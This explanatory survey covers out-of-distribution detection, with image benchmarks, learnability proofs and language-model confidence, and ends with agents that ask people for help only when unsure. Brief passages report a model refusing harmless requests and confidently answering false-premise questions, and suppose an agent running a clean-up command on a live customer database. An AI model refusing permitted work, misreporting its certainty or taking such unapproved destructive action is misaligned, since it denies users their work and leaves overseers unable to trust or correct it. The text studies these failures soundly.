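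The argument about perfect separation is weak, because the unavoidable error can be negligible. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 20 apart overlap everywhere, but a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies fewer than one point in 10²³. A wrong model can detect anomalies better than a perfect one because the best test uses a ratio of densities rather than a single density, and the Glow experiment is an example. The coin argument is stronger. Flagging a run of all heads makes sense if we suspect a coin with two heads, but that suspicion is an assumption about the alternative and doesn't come from the typical set.

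### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an anomaly. If an anomaly is something the source could never produce, its true density is zero in every encoding, since zero divided by any stretching factor is still zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath make this argument in reply to Le Lan and Dinh, and a perfect density model would detect all such inputs. If an anomaly is something rare, such as a patient with an unusual disease in a hospital's records, its density is positive, and changing the encoding can change how that density ranks against those of other inputs.

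Le Lan and Dinh assume positive density everywhere, partly because deep generative models spread probability over the whole input space. They accept that CIFAR-10 and SVHN may not overlap, but add that the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset would make them overlap. The example of the two normal distributions also weakens this point, because distributions can overlap formally without any practical effect.

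Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely tamper with an encoding to mislead a detector, but note that even ordinary pixel values reflect choices in camera design and image processing that are unrelated to anomaly detection. For example, image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, and recovering the amount of light means raising each value to a power of about 2.2. This conversion raises the density of an image with values near 0.2 by 2.4 bits per dimension relative to one with values near 0.8, which is more than twice the gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But the conversion favours dark images, and both datasets contain dark and bright ones, so it probably wouldn't remove the reversal. Pixel values may therefore be a reasonable encoding for comparing two such datasets but a poor one for ranking individual images.

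The argument about encodings is also compatible with any ranking of images by likelihood, so we can't use it to predict which images will score high. The finding that flows predict pixels from their neighbours does explain why smooth images score high.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Autoregressive models provide some evidence that encoding doesn't cause the reversal. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values doesn't change the probabilities, yet it still gives digits a higher likelihood than clothes. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, but note that someone still has to choose the categories. Merging neighbouring brightness levels, for example, can change which image is most probable.

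Kamkari and colleagues used a flow's own samples as the familiar data, so the flow's density was exact by construction. Images of house numbers still received higher densities than the samples. This supports Le Lan and Dinh's general claim that even an exact density can fail to identify anomalies. Estimation error could still explain the failure on real photographs, because a flow gives every image a positive density, while the true distribution of photographs may give some images zero density.

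Encoding images as learned features instead of pixels often improves detection. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Using the model's likelihood to detect CIFAR-100 images gave an AUROC of 0.869, compared with about 0.52 for Glow on pixels. This may be because the features are a better encoding or because their density is easier to estimate. The features also discard part of the image, so switching to them isn't an invertible re-encoding.

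A more direct test would be to re-encode the images invertibly and train the same model again. If both models were perfect, each new density would equal the old one divided by the factor by which the re-encoding stretches volume at that point. Any mismatch would mean that at least one model had an estimation error. If the densities matched this prediction but the ranking of the datasets changed, the encoding would have caused the change. A match wouldn't prove the models right, since both could have the same error.

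Artificial images would avoid this uncertainty. A researcher could write a program that generates two kinds of image with known probabilities and no overlap, then train a model on one kind. If the model gave the other kind a higher likelihood, estimation error would be the only possible cause. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath themselves call the assumption of no overlap untestable.

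## Low confidence as a sign that an input is new

A common rule for using a neural network is to act on its output when confidence is high and ask a person when it is low. The rule adds little computation, because every classifier already computes a confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline uses the same score to detect new inputs.

### From new to unsure, and from unsure to new

Asking for help when confidence is low works as a check for new inputs only if two conditions hold. The network's confidence must be low on new inputs, or the system will act on them without asking. Inputs that get low confidence must also usually be new, or a request for help won't indicate that the system has met something new. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a network with low confidence on every input would never miss a new one, but its requests for help wouldn't distinguish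 new inputs from familiar ones.

Li and colleagues showed that a network can be confident about inputs unlike its training data. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network confidently labelled many clear pictures of dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs had nearly the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. The network only had to learn features that distinguish trucks from cars, and some of those features can also occur in a picture of a dog.

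Low confidence does not always mean that an input is new, because a network can also be unsure when a photograph shows several objects. Suppose a picture from ImageNet's test set shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and all three are among the 1,000 classes. A network that divides its probability equally among them has a confidence of one third, even though nothing about the picture is new. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find images with several objects and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. Scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

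### The cost of a threshold

The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues shows how often both inferences can fail. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 78.3% of the house numbers in SVHN. Suppose a system with this classifier and threshold receives 9,900 familiar images and 100 house numbers. It accepts 9,405 familiar images and about 78 house numbers, and raises an alarm on 495 familiar images and about 22 house numbers.

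The system therefore raises about 517 alarms, and only 22 of them (4.2%) are for new images. High confidence is also weak evidence that an image is not new, because new images make up 1% of the images the system receives and 0.83% of those it accepts.

The share of correct alarms is low partly because new inputs are rare. Even a detector that caught all 100 house numbers but still rejected 495 familiar images would be right in only 17% of its alarms. If half of the images were new, 81% of this classifier's alarms would be right. The share of new images that the classifier misses, 78.3%, doesn't depend on how common they are.

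A higher threshold catches more new images but also rejects more familiar ones, because the confidences of the two groups overlap. The table shows this estimated trade-off for the same 10,000 images. The 95% row uses a published rate, and the other rows come from a smooth curve fitted to that rate and to the published AUROC of 0.850.

| Familiar images accepted | False alarms | New images caught | New images missed | Alarms that are right |
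|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 2 or 3 | 97 or 98 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 495 | 22 | 78 | 4.2% |
| 90% | 990 | 44 | 56 | 4.3% |
| 80% | 1,980 | 73 | 27 | 3.6% |

Accepting 80% of familiar images instead of 95% cuts missed house-number images from 78 to 27 but quadruples the false alarms. To reduce both errors at once, a system needs a score on which familiar images and house numbers overlap less.

A person who checks the 495 false alarms will still correct some of the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. The classifier mislabels 8.87% of CIFAR-10 test images, or about 880 of the 9,900, and mistakes are usually more common where confidence is low. Asking a person to check low-confidence predictions can therefore be a good way to catch errors on familiar inputs, even if it is a poor way to find new inputs.

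### Uncertainty about the label

According to Li and colleagues, a better formula for the score would not solve the problem. A classifier's probabilities measure uncertainty about which known label to choose. They don't show whether the input comes from the training distribution, and ordinary training gives the network no reason to represent that.

One study tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data and three sets of new images: ImageNet-OOD, close-up photographs of textures, and photographs of plants and animals from the website iNaturalist. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the new ones on average. With thresholds set the same way, three other scores computed from the logits each let through more than 60%. A score unrelated to novelty would accept 95% of new images, so confidence gives some information about whether an image is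 new, but most new images still pass. Larger networks did better. The share of texture images accepted fell from 71% for the smallest network to 48% for the largest.

Averages over a dataset can hide kinds of image that a score misses almost entirely. On the textures labelled "striped", every logit-based score did about as well as guessing, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about familiar photographs.

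Li and colleagues found even higher rates for BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A confidence test accepted 95.6% of new sentence pairs taken from image captions. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, it accepted 82.6% according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives a figure above 92%. Failing to notice that the caption pairs come from a new source is not dangerous in itself, because they have the same three possible labels as the training data and the network can be both confident and right about them.

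### Distance between features

Some detectors ignore the probabilities and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues object that this distance depends on what the network has learned to represent. They trained a network to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features lay almost exactly where the cats' did. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

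To estimate how common this overlap is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new images. A real detector would not have examples of the new images to train on. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

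Features that separate new inputs from familiar ones can be obscured by features that don't. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to use the new images to choose those directions. The best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so a developer can't choose them once and reuse them for every kind of new input.

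Adding the confidence score to the feature distance helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets. The network computes the logits from the features, so familiar and new images with the same features also have the same logits.

### More training data and better density models

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, and detection generally improves, but on ImageNet-OOD it improved slowly. Even for the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, the linear classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. Some of the best results arose because the "new" images were not new to the networks. Several had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, before their final training on the 1,000 classes.

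Li and colleagues also argue that a distribution over the weights becomes less useful as training data accumulate. The distribution narrows, the plausible networks agree more, and averaging over them changes the prediction less. They demonstrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation for three classes: airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training examples grew, detection got worse and approached that of a network with fixed weights, even though training on more pictures of trucks doesn't make unfamiliar objects any less common. The argument is weaker for features that stay at zero throughout training, because more examples don't reduce the variance of their weights.

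Density models show a related conflict, because fitting familiar data better can make them worse at detecting new inputs. In an example by Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, new inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The best model of the familiar data is centred at 0, and its likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred at −1 fits the familiar data worse, by 0.5 nats on average, but its AUROC is 0.919. Moving the centre further left improves detection only slightly. The error helps only because it shifts the centre away from the new inputs. If the new inputs were centred at −2, the model centred at −1 would do no better than guessing.

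The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted one bell curve per ImageNet class to a network's features, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did this, the fit to familiar images steadily worsened and the detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

They also tested a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. They used its training error as a novelty signal, which worked fairly well for detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to pictures of textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on such pictures.

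Part of the difficulty is that a density model describes more detail than the task needs. Suppose half of the familiar pictures show cats of 10 equally common breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed assigns 5% to each cat breed and 0.05% to each dog breed. By that measure, every dog looks a hundred times less familiar than every cat, so the measure is useless for detecting a new animal such as a horse. Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the attributes that matter for the decision, but someone has to choose those attributes.

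### What familiar examples alone can teach

These experiments concern particular detectors, and a better one might exist. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether any algorithm could succeed. In their setting, an algorithm sees only familiar examples and must produce a rule for accepting or rejecting later inputs. Each situation it might face pairs a source of familiar inputs with a source of new ones. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every one.

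If the set contains all possible pairs, no algorithm succeeds, because the two sources can overlap. When both can produce the same input, the best decision depends on which produces it more often, and familiar examples provide no information about the other source.

Even when familiar and new inputs don't overlap, detection isn't always learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard fully connected networks, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result has little practical use for them. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, a number with 7,399 digits. On a finite set, an algorithm can succeed by accepting only the inputs it has already seen, which in practice would mean rejecting nearly every new photograph, even of a familiar subject such as a cat.

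Detection is learnable when the sources of the training data and the new inputs lie a minimum distance apart and the inputs come from a bounded region. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is possible for images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style, but may be impossible for similar ones. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every case.

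Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability. An algorithm may use the data to determine how many examples it needs, whereas the earlier definition requires one number that suffices for every situation in the set. Even under the relaxed definition, detection can be unlearnable when familiar and new inputs don't overlap. Suppose the familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every new input equals one particular number in that range that never occurs among the familiar ones. A detector that accepts numbers it hasn't seen will probably accept this one too, while one that rejects them will reject nearly all familiar inputs, since those rarely repeat. The possible rules are very simple, because each excludes a single number, so the example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that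 detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple family of rules contains a perfect one.

If a share α of all inputs is new, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where new and familiar inputs don't overlap. With 1% new inputs, that limit is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error of a system that accepts every input.

Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions under which detection works. If new inputs are known to always be more than a distance τ from familiar ones, the algorithm can safely accept anything within τ of a training example. Detection also works if there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of either the familiar or the new inputs can change, because a smooth density has little probability close to its edge. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real datasets have such properties. However, the gap must exist in the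 representation the detector uses, and the features of cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment had no gap between them. The detector can also need an enormous number of training examples, because the neighbourhoods it accepts must cover nearly all familiar inputs.

### Benchmarks on which confidence does well

In standard tests, low confidence is often one of the better signs that an input is new. These tests distinguish a semantic shift, which introduces a new class of object, from a covariate shift, which changes how familiar classes look, for example through blur. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that runs many detectors under the same conditions, calls new images near if they show only a semantic shift and far if their style also clearly differs. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far images include digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

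Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods. The table gives the AUROC for confidence and for the Mahalanobis distance.

| Trained on | Confidence, near | Confidence, far | Mahalanobis, near | Mahalanobis, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.619 | 0.747 |
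| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH, which simplifies a network's internal signals before computing a score, reached 0.957 on far images for the full ImageNet but only 0.785 for CIFAR-10, well below plain confidence. Changes to training can also make confidence more useful. LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training, reached 0.967 on far images for CIFAR-10, but it scored 0.746 on near images for the full ImageNet, slightly worse than ordinary training.

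A more recent comparison also favours ordinary classifiers. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained the same network five times with each of four objectives, including the usual cross-entropy loss and one that pulls examples of a class together in feature space. They scored images by the entropy of the class probabilities instead of the confidence. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection overall. Its AUROCs for images near to and far from the training data were 0.882 and 0.910 on CIFAR-10, 0.809 and 0.805 on CIFAR-100, and 0.835 and 0.912 on 200 ImageNet classes.

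These results conflict less with the critique than they seem to, because the two sides use different measures. If the scores of familiar and new images followed bell curves of equal width, a network with an AUROC of 0.88 would still accept about half of the new images at the 95% threshold. With AUROCs of 0.852 and 0.760, the ImageNet results in the table, it would accept 57% and 74%. For a network of the same design, Li and colleagues measured 66% on textures, 70% on iNaturalist and 77% on ImageNet-OOD. Ranking images by confidence can therefore beat most competing methods even if a confidence threshold accepts most of the new images. Genç and colleagues didn't measure acceptance at a fixed threshold.

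ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, which makes it hard to judge by content which new images are similar to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the datasets into near and far partly by how difficult they were for detectors, so the higher scores on far images are to some extent true by definition.

Most of these tests leave out familiar objects with a changed appearance. A dog classifier, for example, should ideally still recognise a blurred dog with confidence. Zhang and colleagues added such pictures, including corrupted photographs and drawings of ImageNet classes, to the test's familiar inputs and found that this posed a serious challenge for every method. Li and colleagues argue that developers deliberately build networks whose outputs stay the same when an object moves or its lighting changes, so they shouldn't also expect to detect those changes from the outputs.

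### Language models and unfamiliar questions

A language model has at least two kinds of confidence. Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words or word fragments of its answer. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. A question can also be new in two ways. It can have an unfamiliar style or subject, which the likelihood ratios for text are meant to detect, or it can use familiar words to ask for something the training data can't supply. For example, "Who won the third Nobel Prize awarded to Marie Curie's husband?" reads like many real questions, but it has no answer because Pierre Curie won only one.

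*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. When questions rested on false premises, the model answered with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100 instead of abstaining. It also refused some harmless requests. On ordinary factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 and hardly varied. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.471, slightly worse than guessing, so no threshold on stated confidence would have helped. Outside programs can't access the model's internal probabilities, which may contain information that the stated confidence lacks.

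*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated confidence and token confidence on the same answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten choices per question. The models answered only 16% to 29% correctly. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence. In the worst cases, a model stated high confidence even though its token probabilities were spread over several choices. The strongest current models are far more accurate, so the gap may be a different size for them.

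Token confidence isn't always better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that their ranking can change with how they are measured, even when the answers are identical. It also cites one earlier study that found stated confidence better calibrated and another that found token confidence better for less common questions. Of these results, the last is the closest to a test on unfamiliar material, but the answer to an uncommon question can still be in the training data.

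The numerical results above come mostly from difficult or ordinary questions. They show that stated confidence can stay high when answers are wrong, so it is unsafe as the only trigger for asking. They don't measure stated confidence on questions about invented people or events after training, where it could be more or less reliable.

Low confidence is not a reliable sign that an input is new for language models either. A model asked to name a prime number below 10 might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 25% each. Its confidence in each answer is low, although all four are correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a family of scores in which confidence is 1 when all the probability is on one meaning and falls towards 0 as the probability spreads over several. These scores fall both when the model lacks the knowledge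 to answer and when the question has many correct answers.

### An agent that asks only when unsure

An agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages, can use the same rule: it asks a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold and otherwise acts. If its confidence behaved like that of the CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, then in 10,000 decisions, 100 of them in unfamiliar situations, it would ask about 517 times and act without asking in 78 of the unfamiliar situations. The real rates depend on the model, the signal and the tasks, so a developer would have to measure them in situations new to the agent.

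Many of the agent's questions would still be worth asking. If a user has two colleagues called Anna and tells the agent to write to Anna, it should ask which one, even though nothing about the request is new. The greater risk is in the actions it takes without asking. An agent that has only worked with test databases might confidently run a familiar clean-up command on a database that customers are using, because the change of database may not affect its confidence.

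If an agent asks a person for help whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, raising the threshold helps it flag new inputs only if its confidence is at least somewhat lower on them. An agent that states a confidence close to 99 out of 100 on nearly everything would almost never ask at a threshold of 80 and would ask almost constantly at 100. A person who receives few questions from it can't tell whether its work is familiar or its confidence is high everywhere.
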